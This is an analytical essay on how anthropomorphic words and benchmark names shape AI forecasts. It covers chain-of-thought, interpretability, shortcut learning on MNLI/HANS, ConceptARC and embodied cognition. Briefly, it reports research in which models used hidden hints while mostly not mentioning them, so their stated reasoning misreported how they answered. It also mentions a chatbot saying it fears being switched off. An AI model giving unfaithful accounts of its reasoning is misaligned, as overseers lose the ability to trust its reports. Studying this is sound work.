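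Both experiments also left some of the most suggestive words in place. The plain articles about language models still mentioned "deep learning" and the "AI boom", and Inie and colleagues' DermAI Scan had the same name in both pitches. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) cites research in which people associated the term "artificial intelligence" with more competent machines than they did "decision support systems" or "sophisticated statistical models". This is some evidence that a name affects estimates of ability, at least when it refers to the whole technology.

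A smaller experiment bears on whether people generalise from what a system appears to do. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an assistant with one function or three, with or without a short rationale. Those who saw three functions thought the assistant could do more, but they did not reliably think it more intelligent or trustworthy. Showing a rationale also made no reliable difference to perceived intelligence. The sample is too small to rule out modest effects.

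Humanlike design has changed people's opinions more consistently than humanlike description has. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) reports an experiment in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had humanlike features, and another in which anthropomorphism was among the strongest predictors of trust in robots. A chatbot that calls itself "I" may therefore influence people more than an article about it does.

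Writers don't always distinguish humanlike design from humanlike description, or report null results. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) cites Inie and colleagues among scholars who associate perceiving programs as humanlike with excessive trust and inflated expectations. Inie and colleagues discuss those risks, but their experiment found no overall effect on trust.

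These studies recruited members of the public, while many of the forecasters Mitchell discusses are AI researchers. She claims that shorthand can "unconsciously shape" how even experts see their systems. The LessWrong reviewer thinks it is sometimes fine for researchers to use shorthand among themselves because they can translate it. But people who can translate a word can still be influenced by it. A direct test would give two groups of forecasters the same results, describe the system to one group as a "reasoning model" and to the other as a model that writes intermediate text, and compare when each group expects some later ability to arrive. None of these studies ran such a test, so the effect of words on expert forecasts is still a guess.

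### Reasoning, thinking and hallucination

In 2022, researchers at Google found that language models solved more problems when a prompt led them to write out intermediate steps before answering. They called these steps a "chain of thought". LaCroix and colleagues point out that the paper left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", despite having "Elicits Reasoning" in its title. They describe the method as simply instructing a model to generate some text before the answer. This is a fair description of the original technique, but developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to write such text, and they market the results as reasoning models.

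The intermediate text clearly helps, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 games. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each word it produces, so on a long problem it has to write down partial results and use them later, like a person multiplying large numbers on paper. This is the best argument for calling the text "reasoning".

Critics reply that the text a model writes can be useful without meaning what it seems to mean. In 2025, a group at Arizona State University trained small models to write out a search before solving a maze. Models trained on search records from other problems did about as well as those trained on the correct records. The text can also be wrong about how a model reached its answer. When Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions that year, the models often used a hint but mentioned it in less than half of those cases.

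The maze result suggests that not every trace should be read as an argument, though it comes from small models on an artificial task. The hint result shows that a trace can be a poor explanation of a model's answer, but the model may still have reasoned, since people also give false accounts of how they reached a conclusion. For forecasting, it matters more whether the trace helps a model solve problems unlike those in its training.

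Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview with Mitchell by asking whether a language model reasons like humans or just produces text that looks like reasoning. The question leaves out the possibility that a model reasons in some other way. Mitchell allows for that possibility when she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms.

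People use the word "hallucination" when a model presents something false as fact. Hou and colleagues note the objection that the word suggests a system that has experiences and perceives things. It could also suggest an occasional illness in a healthy mind, which could lead a forecaster to expect a cure. But a model produces true and false statements by the same basic process, so there may be no separate fault to remove. "False statement" would work as well in most sentences, without implying anything about how easy the problem is to fix.

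### Earning a word by prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended applying mental words to machines on practical grounds. It is far easier to predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, then working out what it ought to do, than by tracing the electricity through its chips or working through its code. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He held that a system really has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour this way over a wide range of situations, and that there is nothing more to having them.

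On this view, Silver was entitled to say that AlphaGo "thought it would win", because describing AlphaGo this way lets us predict a lot about how it plays. It doesn't help us predict what AlphaGo would do in a kitchen, and forecasters go wrong when they use such words outside the range of situations where they support predictions. The predictions also have to be made before the event, because afterwards we can explain nearly anything a system does by inventing a suitable belief for it.

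Bender and Inie quote McDermott with approval, but they set a stricter standard than he did. They write that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence "does not make a system 'intelligent'". McDermott allowed that a researcher could prove that a program deserved such a word, whereas it is unclear what evidence Bender and Inie would accept. Their standard may be right for deciding whether a machine is intelligent, but it is less useful to a forecaster, who mainly needs to know what machines will do.

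Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, takes a position between theirs and Dennett's. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, he advises readers to remember that a model asked who first walked on the Moon is only predicting likely words. He is reluctant to say that a model on its own "believes" its answer, because it can't check the answer against the world and revise it. He is more willing to use such words for a larger system that contains the model and can look things up or act. Many systems now search the web and run code, so his reason for caution is weaker now than when he wrote in 2022.

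In later work, Shanahan and two colleagues suggested describing a chatbot as playing a character. If the chatbot writes that it is afraid of being switched off, we can say that the character is afraid, and expect its next lines to fit, without deciding whether the model feels anything. Words like "afraid" then keep most of their value for predicting what the chatbot will write.

### Descriptions that promise too little

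A plain description can also mislead. Someone who heard in 2020 that GPT-3 only predicted text might have concluded, wrongly, that it couldn't translate. The word "autocomplete" misleads in the same way, and it also suggests a feature on a phone.

Bender and Inie suggest talking about what people use a system for, and saying that it is "good for" a task instead of "good at" it. This keeps attention on the people responsible, which is one of their main aims. But a forecaster also needs to know what a system could do that no one has tried yet. For example, a list of a language model's uses would not have included proving theorems before anyone had asked it to prove one.

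Sceptics can also read too much into a human word. If "reasoning" means what people do when they reason, then any difference in a machine's method looks like proof that it can't reason. The LessWrong reviewer accuses Mitchell of a similar mistake, arguing that biases and irrational habits may be closely tied to human thought without being necessary to machine thought.

### Looking inside the model

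McDermott wanted researchers to show that a program's loop did some part of understanding. With a program from 1976, they could read the code. A language model has billions of connection strengths that no person wrote, so researchers have had to develop ways to find out what happens inside it, which is called interpretability.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which looked for features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to something recognisable. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active on the way to the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had combined two facts through an intermediate step, rather than simply memorising that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".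 Combining facts in this way is a modest part of what people mean by reasoning.

The same study describes a case where it would be fair to say that Haiku added two numbers, but not that it explained how. When Haiku added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, Haiku described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do.

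The researchers also traced some hallucinations. Haiku tended to decline to answer by default, but features for familiar names suppressed this tendency. If a name was familiar but the model had little other information about the person, it could make up an answer. "Hallucination" is a poor name for this process, which is closer to mistaking familiarity for knowledge. The second description gives engineers a better idea of what to change.

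These methods have serious limits. The researchers worked with a simplified substitute for the network, and said they got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of their prompts. They also had to name the features themselves, and "Texas" could be a wishful mnemonic just as UNDERSTAND was. The replacement test helps rule this out, because swapping in California would have been unlikely to produce the right capital if the original feature were not really about Texas.

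Even when a word passes such a test, only part of its everyday meaning applies to the program. The researchers found that when Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, it had candidate rhymes active before it began the second line, and that suppressing one made it write towards another. They called this planning, but it covered only a single line of verse. A forecaster who wants to know when models will be able to plan a year of research would need to test them on much longer projects.

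## What benchmark names promise and what the tests measure

AI researchers also name their tests after mental abilities, and Mitchell counts many of these names as wishful mnemonics. Her examples include the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) and two tests named after question answering and reading comprehension. After programs outscored people on such tests, one article was headlined "Computers are getting better than humans at reading".

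Mitchell has two complaints about such conclusions. The tests cover only a small part of what their names suggest, and a program can get the right answers on many without having the skill in the name. A test that is too narrow for its name can still measure a real skill. A child who passes a spelling test can spell, even if the school calls it a writing test. To show that a program lacks even the narrow skill, researchers have to find out how it got its answers.

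### The doctor and the actor

One of GLUE's nine tasks uses a collection of sentence pairs called MNLI. For each pair, a program has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. BERT, a Google language model that was among the best in 2019, got 84 percent of the pairs right. Crowd workers got 92 percent in a separate study.

A program can sometimes do well on such a test by using a shortcut, a statistical regularity in the data that leads to correct answers without the intended skill. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) checked whether BERT and three other programs used the simple shortcut of answering that the second sentence follows from the first whenever the first contains all of its words. Given "The doctor was paid by the actor", this shortcut correctly accepts "The actor paid the doctor". It also wrongly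 accepts "The doctor paid the actor", because it ignores word order.

This shortcut usually gives the right answer on the MNLI training pairs it applies to. In 2,419 pairs, the second sentence uses only words from the first, and in 2,158 of those (89 percent) it follows from the first. In about half of the exceptions, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, and a program could handle those with another shortcut.

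McCoy and colleagues therefore used templates to generate 30,000 new pairs, which they called HANS. The shortcut gives the right answer for only half of them. On the pairs that tested word overlap, BERT was right 95 percent of the time when the second sentence followed, and 16 percent of the time when it didn't. It wrongly accepted every sentence of the type "The doctor paid the actor". Crowd workers got only 76 percent of HANS right, but they did about equally well whether or not the second sentence followed, so they were probably not using the shortcut. Three people trained in linguistics got 97 percent.

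These results show that a program can score 84 percent on MNLI while ignoring who did what to whom, but not that BERT got most of its score that way. The 2,419 pairs are only 0.6 percent of MNLI's training data, so the strict shortcut would hardly affect the total. BERT may have used a looser version, in which more shared words make "follows" a more likely answer, or it may have handled ordinary pairs more sensibly.

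Further training removed the errors without clearly producing the skill. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT got nearly everything on HANS right. They then left out some types of pair to test whether BERT would generalize to them. It apparently learned to give every passive the same answer, since it accepted all the invalid passives when trained only on valid ones and rejected all the valid passives when trained only on invalid ones.

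### Later models on the same items

Four years later, *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reported that DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, got 98 percent of the word-overlap pairs right after training on ordinary MNLI data. McCoy and colleagues had mostly blamed that data, but a better model could evidently learn from it without adopting the shortcut.

*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) found that GPT-4 correctly rejected more than 90 percent of the invalid word-overlap pairs. But it did worse than chance on the invalid pairs that test two narrower shortcuts, such as accepting "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran." *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) found that models trained on MNLI answered "follows" for 94.7 percent of the pairs in HANS. That answer is correct for only half of the pairs, so the models got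 at most about 55 percent right.

Recent models still get some credit they may not deserve. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports how models scored on MNLI after all the nouns were deleted. Without nouns, nobody can tell what many of the sentences are about, yet GPT-4o kept 56 percent of its accuracy above chance, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49 percent and Mistral Large 3 kept 36 percent. An older model trained on MNLI kept 72 percent. The remaining words can give legitimate clues, since a negation or a verb sometimes settles the answer. But a model could also have memorised the test items, which have been on the web for years, or learned the habits of the people who wrote them. On ANLI, a similar test whose items people wrote to fool models, GPT-4o kept only 26 percent.

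A forecaster who mistook BERT's score for language understanding in 2019 would have overestimated BERT. Concluding from the errors about the doctor and the actor that the skill was decades away would also have been wrong, since DeBERTa made hardly any of them by 2023. Finding a shortcut shows that a score overstates what a program can do now, but it gives much less information about how long the real skill will take to develop.

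### Whether a test fits its name

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. One way to check this is to compare the test with others. Scores on a reading test should agree closely with scores on other reading tests (convergent validity) and less closely with scores on arithmetic tests (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

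Discriminant validity is hard to establish for language models because their scores tend to rise together. Suppose a reading benchmark has a correlation of 0.7 with both another reading benchmark and an arithmetic benchmark. A high score on it is then as good a sign of arithmetic skill as of reading skill. It may still be a useful test of a model's overall capability, but these correlations don't show that it measures reading in particular.

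The largest study of the problem is *Measuring what Matters* (2025), in which Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Expert reviewers recorded what ability each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used to test that ability, how the designers scored the answers, and what they claimed from the scores. The reviewers found weaknesses at each stage. Many articles used contested terms such as "reasoning" without clearly defining them, and only about 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models.

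The lack of statistical tests matters because benchmarks are often small. Suppose one model gets 80 percent of 500 questions right and another gets 82 percent. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so the two-point gap could easily be luck. Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for designing new benchmarks. They also warn that a weak link between a test and the ability it is named for can mislead policymakers as well as scientists.

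Mitchell goes further in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her 2025 NeurIPS keynote, where she writes that a model's benchmark performance rarely predicts its real-world capabilities. She is right in the sense that a 90 percent score on a medical exam doesn't mean a model will handle 90 percent of a doctor's cases. Her claim is more doubtful for comparisons between models, because a model that scores much higher than another on many benchmarks is usually more useful. Forecasters who extrapolate a trend need scores that rank models correctly, but predicting when AI will reach some level of practical skill takes much more information, which a benchmark's name can't provide.

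### The horse that could do arithmetic

In the same essay, Mitchell argues that AI researchers should learn from people who study animals and infants, which, like AI systems, can't explain their thinking. She cites Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, as a warning. Hans answered questions by tapping his hoof, and seemed able to do sums, read a clock and identify the composer of a piece of music. Observers suspected the trainer of signalling to him, but Hans could still answer when the trainer was away. In 1904 an official investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine.

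The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then tried other conditions. Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Pfungst concluded in 1907 that the horse was watching for small changes of expression that told him when to stop tapping. The questioners made these changes without meaning to, and even Pfungst couldn't suppress his own. Sending the trainer away had ruled out one kind of trick, but other questioners still gave the cue.

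Mitchell draws six principles from such research:

1. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human traits in animals and machines.
2. They should doubt every explanation, including their own, and run control experiments to test the alternatives.
3. They should vary the test items to see whether the ability holds up.
4. They should look for the mechanism behind a success.
5. They should ask whether a score reflects the underlying ability or something incidental to the test.
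6. They should study errors, and publish results that fail to support a hypothesis.

Mitchell considers the second principle perhaps the most important, and illustrates it with a dispute about infants. In 2007, researchers showed infants a wooden shape trying to climb a hill. One puppet helped it up and another pushed it down, and nearly all the infants then reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help others. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, infants tended to prefer the puppet that had pushed it down. The original study's first author disputed this in 2015 with new experiments, and in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for either puppet.

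AI researchers can vary their tests much more easily than infant researchers can, because a program doesn't get tired or upset. But they have less time, because their subjects change quickly. The dispute about infants has lasted 17 years, and infants in 2024 were the same kind of subject as infants in 2007. Developers replace a leading language model within months, so a careful study often describes a system that few people still use. Mitchell complains that reviewers dismiss negative results for this reason. The reviewers are wrong to do so if successive generations of models show the same weakness, but researchers have to repeat the experiment on newer models to find out.

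### Analogies in a strange alphabet

Mitchell's group has tested how well language models handle analogies. One kind of problem, which her doctoral adviser Douglas Hofstadter devised, uses strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to? Most people replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet and answer pqrt. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or exceeded human accuracy on problems like this and on most of the other analogy tests they tried.

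Martha Lewis and Mitchell suspected that GPT-3 relied on familiar material. They made up alphabets by moving some of the letters or replacing letters with symbols, then gave people and several GPT models the same kind of problem in these alphabets. If b and u swap places, for example, the alphabet begins a, u, c, d, and b follows t. If auc changes to aud, then rst should change to rsb, but a solver that uses the ordinary alphabet will answer rsu. People did about as well with the new alphabets as with the old one, but the models did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell found a similar pattern in most of their variations on the other tests.

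Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered problems also required solvers to keep track of positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models do badly for reasons that have little to do with analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did.

This is a good reply to the claim that the models can't find the analogy. GPT-4 had to work out the rule before it could write code to apply it, and the code only helped it keep its place. But this doesn't show that GPT-3's original result, achieved without code, measured general skill. People solved the altered problems without a computer, so the models as first tested were still more fragile than people. The version with code is probably more relevant to forecasting what AI systems will do, because developers now routinely let models run code.

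### Right answers and the rules behind them

Mitchell's group has also worked for several years with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in the style of the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks. The solver works out a rule from example grids, and each puzzle tests one simple concept out of 16, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev found in their 2023 paper *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* that GPT-4 scored well below people on these puzzles, and that a version that could see images did even worse.

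Two years later, OpenAI's o3 got 77 percent of the grids right, against 73 percent for people. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked whether o3 had found the rules the designers had in mind. They had o3 and two other models state a rule along with each grid, then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit the examples.

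In one puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. Claude Sonnet 4 stated that rule, but Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by colour number, and removing the first two. This fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid. Researchers assign the colour numbers when they turn the pictures into text, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and so on. The numbers are supposed to be arbitrary, and a person looking at the coloured grid never sees them.

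The researchers tested the models with text and with images. The results below, in percent, are for models that could also run Python code:

| | Right grid, text | Unintended or wrong rule, among right grids in text | Right grid, images | Intended rule, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | about 27 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | about 19 | 6.9 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | about 27 | 5.8 | 23.5 |

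People, who saw only images, gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 7 percent of their correct grids. Accuracy in text therefore made the models look more like people than they were. With images, accuracy understated the similarity, because models often stated the intended rule but then failed to produce the grid, for instance by misjudging its size. A forecaster who saw only o3's score on images without code, which was below 6 percent, would have badly underestimated how often it could find the idea behind a puzzle.

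The original ConceptARC study asked its human participants to write down their rules before any model came close to human performance, so Mitchell's group did not start looking at rules only after a model had beaten people on the old standard. However, for about 19 percent of the grids that people got right, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26 percent instead of 7, almost the same as o3's 27. That is very unlikely, but the true difference could be a good deal smaller than the reported one.

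A model's stated rule may also differ from the process that produced its answer. The rule is a reasonable clue to that process, because Beger and colleagues found that it matched the grid in over 90 percent of the cases they examined. But on a subset of the puzzles, a model's rules fell into the same group in all three attempts only a little over half the time.

Their last experiment doesn't use stated rules. They replaced the ten colour numbers with symbols such as ! and %, and gave GPT-5.2 the public puzzles from the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks. On the first, its score fell from 77 to 63 percent in one run and from 81 to 67 in another. On the second, it fell from about 23 percent to 17 in one run and 13 in the other. Only the arbitrary code for the colours had changed, so some of the original score depended on familiarity with the usual numbers. But GPT-5.2 kept around four-fifths of its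 score on the first benchmark, so familiarity can't account for most of that score.

Two of the same researchers joined a larger project that tests whether the models succeed consistently. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. They tested models with publicly available weights, and the best one got 63.5 percent of the grids right. It did well on puzzles about the centre of a grid and badly on puzzles about counting. Every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles.

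That last figure is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. If a model had a 63.5 percent chance of getting any grid right, whatever the puzzle, it would get all ten right about 1 percent of the time. The best model must therefore have found rules that worked reliably on some puzzles and failed on others. Even someone who knew every rule but got one grid in ten wrong would get all ten right on only 35 percent of the puzzles.

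Mondorf and colleagues also looked at activity inside the models. Puzzles that called for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced similar patterns even when their rules were different. The patterns were much less similar for puzzles that shared a concept, such as "inside and outside". The models seem to form abstractions, but not mainly the ones the designers named the puzzles after.

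### Fair tests for machines

Some philosophers and psychologists object that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. They distinguish performance, what someone does on a particular test, from competence, the underlying ability. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines often ignore this distinction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't understand the question's wording.

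Mitchell accepts the distinction and bases her fifth principle on it. She cites an experiment in which Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested small language models on grammar. The models answered badly when asked whether a sentence was grammatical, even though they had learned the grammar well enough to usually give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one.

Scoring can hide an ability in the same way. With the nouns removed from MNLI, GPT-4o began to favour one answer, giving it for 65 percent of the pairs instead of 38 percent. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* reports that accuracy fell by 28.2 points, or by 20.9 points after a correction for the favoured answer.

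The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls a related mistake "anthropofabulation", which is judging other minds against an exaggerated picture of our own. People take shortcuts in reading too. McCoy and colleagues mention an experiment in which people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some of them then wrongly said that Jerry had played the violin. The human score of 76 percent on HANS comes from 95 crowd workers who passed some very easy control questions. The researchers excluded another 105 who failed them. This is a sensible way to screen out people who aren't paying attention, but such exclusions are usually left out of headlines about "human performance".

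Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two forms of what they call anthropocentric bias. Researchers may overlook an obstacle that keeps a model from showing what it can do. They may also dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. A critic could say the ConceptARC study shows the second bias, since a rule about colour numbers isn't wrong merely because no person would think of it. Beger and colleagues agree that such rules aren't errors, but they worry that the rules won't work on new cases. GPT-5.2's trouble with symbols gives that worry some support.

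An experiment on nested sentences shows how much a fair comparison can matter. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", a reader has to match "holds" with "man" and "are" with "keys", despite the nouns in between. Earlier research had found that language models handled such sentences less reliably than people. Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, noticed that the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had received neither. He gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, which was still much less help than the people had received. The models then did better than the people and handled deeper nesting than the original study had tested on humans. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences when they started.

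Lampinen identified a specific obstacle, removed it and showed that the models improved. Webb, Holyoak and Lu did the same when they let GPT-4 run code. Without such an experiment, people can use the distinction between performance and competence to excuse any failure. That distinction would have been a weak excuse for BERT, because HANS used the same kind of question as MNLI, and nearly all of BERT's errors were in the direction the shortcut predicts.

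The distinction also limits how much a critic can conclude from a failed test. Mitchell told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that she didn't think language models yet had the world models and capacity for analogy that people use to deal with novelty. According to Quanta Magazine, she also argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. If she is right, test results can't support much confidence that an ability is either missing or present. Forecasters can avoid part of this difficulty by predicting something more definite than "reasoning", such as when a model will match a group of people, given the same instructions and practice, on letter-string problems in an alphabet that nobody has seen before.

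## Whether intelligence needs a body

Most AI benchmarks score a program's answers to text or pictures, as if the ability being tested didn't require a body. The fourth fallacy Mitchell describes is the assumption behind this, that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell traces it to a model psychologists adopted in the mid-twentieth century, which treats the mind as a kind of computer that takes in information, processes it and produces behaviour. In this model, the body supplies the input and carries out the output, but the thinking happens in between, so a machine could do it without a body.

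### Symbols, connections and operations

Mitchell finds the assumption that intelligence doesn't need a body in both of the main traditions in AI. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a physical symbol system, roughly a digital computer, has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". If such a system is sufficient, the right program could make a computer generally intelligent even without a body. Neural network researchers gave up the emphasis on symbols but mostly kept the assumption. Mitchell compares today's networks to a brain in a vat, which takes in data but never acts on the world.

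Some researchers compare machines with the brain by counting connections or operations. Mitchell quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said that understanding documents at a human level would probably take trillions of connections, as in the brain. The largest networks then had only billions, but he was sure that "the hardware people will fix that". She also quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who in 2020 thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain at its tasks. Mitchell sums up the assumption behind such estimates as "No body needed!" At Carlsmith's rate, a brain would do about 10²⁴ operations in thirty years, which is in the middle of Erdil's range.

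But Carlsmith added that the machine would need the right software, which might be very hard to create. His figure is for running a mind that already exists. Someone could accept that figure and still think the software can develop only in a system with a body.

In *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, the LessWrong reviewer answers Mitchell by treating the body as extra computing power. People doing geometry may use their eyes, arms and hands as well as their brains, so matching a person might take 2, 10 or 100 times more than 10¹⁵ operations a second. The reviewer thinks the difference won't matter in the long run. A commenter thought even a factor of 2 was too high, estimating that the brain's connections hold about 344 terabytes (86 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 4 bytes) and that holding up three fingers to count adds almost nothing.

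A factor of 100 could matter in the short run, because developers would need almost seven years to make up the difference if the computing power available to them doubled every year. But there is no evidence that the factor is that large, and estimates for the brain alone differ by as much. Moravec's figure of ten trillion operations a second is a hundredth of Carlsmith's.

The reviewer's reply deals only with the amount of computation, while the cognitive scientists Mitchell cites are mostly interested in what thoughts consist of and where they come from.

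### Four claims with one name

People use the term "embodied cognition" for at least four claims:

1. The body shapes human concepts.
2. People store concepts in sensory and motor form.
3. A learner has to act in the world to acquire concepts.
4. Any intelligence must have a body.

The body almost certainly shapes human concepts. People probably count in tens because they have ten fingers, and they talk about "grasping" an idea. Their surroundings shape concepts too. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (2025) gives the examples of handedness, which is a fact about the body, and gravity, which is part of people's surroundings.

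The claim about storage goes further and implies that understanding the word "kick" consists partly of re-running the brain processes used for kicking. Mitchell quotes a similar definition from the psychologist Rebecca Fincher-Kiefer, who says our knowledge of concepts depends on the body and is not "amodal, symbolic, or abstract".

Neither claim gives forecasters much reason to change their dates, because both are about how people think. A calculator adds correctly without fingers, and a machine might store the meaning of "kick" in some other form. Forecasts should change if learning requires action, because developers would then need robots or good simulations, which are slower and more expensive to learn from than text. If intelligence is impossible without a body, human-level AI also can't arrive until someone builds a suitable one.

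Mitchell's evidence is almost all about people. She cites research on close links between the brain systems for thinking and those for sensing and moving, and quotes the neuroscientist Don Tucker, "There are no brain parts for disembodied cognition." This is relevant to how people form and store concepts, but to reach a conclusion about machines, she would also need to show that any intelligence must work as ours does.

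### Handing over a pen

In one of the best-known experiments on how people store meaning, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked 35 people in 2002 to judge whether sentences made sense and to answer by moving a hand toward or away from their body. Some sentences described a movement toward the reader, such as "Art handed you the pen", and others described one away, such as "You handed Art the pen". People responded faster when their hand moved in the direction the sentence described. The difference was 155 milliseconds, or almost 9 percent of the average response time of 1,766 milliseconds. We would expect this if people understand a sentence by simulating the action, because the simulation would prepare the hand to move the same way.

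Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, repeated a version of the experiment in 18 laboratories. Glenberg also took part. The researchers decided in advance that an effect below 2.5 percent would be too small to matter and that one above 5 percent would agree with the earlier work. They recruited 1,492 people and kept 1,278, mostly because they excluded people who made too many errors. Native English speakers took this long, in milliseconds, to begin moving:

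| | Hand moves toward the body | Hand moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes movement toward the body | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Sentence describes movement away | 1,941 | 1,942 |

The two matching cells add up to 3,870, as do the two mismatched cells, so matching made no difference to these averages. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect ran from about −0.6 to 0.4 percent. None of the 18 laboratories found a statistically significant effect.

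*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* (2023) defends the original finding by pointing out that participants in almost every laboratory formed two clusters, one with a positive effect and one with a negative effect, which could cancel out in the average. The task was also complicated, since participants had to listen to each sentence, decide whether to respond at all, and follow a new signal for the direction.

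The clusters may result from differences in sentence length. Participants were assigned to four lists, which put different sentences in the matching condition. The recordings lasted between one and two seconds, and response times were measured from the start of the sentence. A list with longer sentences in the matching condition would therefore make its participants look slower when the directions matched, and a list with shorter ones would make them look faster. Even if the clusters are real, the simulation theory gives no reason to expect a match to slow half the participants down.

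A successful replication would have been ambiguous too. *Sentence-based mental simulations* notes that many of the sentences end in words such as "to you". People might react to those last words without simulating the whole event.

Morey and colleagues warn against treating their result as decisive evidence against the embodied approach, because they tested only one version of one experiment. Brain-imaging studies have also found activity in the motor system when people process language, which might be part of understanding a sentence or might be a by-product. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) judges that researchers now mostly agree that people use both sensory and abstract representations, and that the evidence strongly favours abstract ones in areas like mathematics. If so, people store some but not all concepts in sensory and motor form.

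### Colour without sight

Studies of people blind from birth address more directly how a learner acquires concepts. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) summarise several studies which found that people born with limited or no sight can represent colour concepts and respond to them much as sighted people do. Someone who has never seen red must have learned a good deal about it from what other people say.

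But these people can still touch, hear and move things. Xu and colleagues point out that information from touch is correlated with visual knowledge, so losing one sense doesn't remove everything it would have taught. Helen Keller, who often comes up in this debate, could feel, smell and taste, and Chalmers adds that she was not born deaf or blind. He knows of nobody who has lived from birth without any working senses, and thinks such a person would very likely never be able to think.

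Studies of blind people can therefore show that a learner can do without sight for many purposes, but not that it can do without a body.

### Smelling a flower, or using one's torso

A language model trained only on text is the closest thing researchers have to a learner without senses. Xu and colleagues compared four models with people on about 4,442 words, using ratings that 829 people had given for one collection and 3,500 for another. The ratings covered 18 features, seven of which didn't refer to any particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six others measured how much people experience a thing through a given sense, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of a given part of the body. For example, people rated how much they experience a flower by smelling and how much by using the torso.

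GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images. The researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. The table counts the features on which they found no credible evidence that the model did worse:

| | No particular sense or movement (7 features) | Senses (6 features) | Movements (5 features) |
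|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

The models did worse on the senses than on the more abstract features, and worst on movements. But all six successes on senses and movements came from GPT-4. Training on images can't by itself explain GPT-4's successes, because Gemini was also trained on images and had none.

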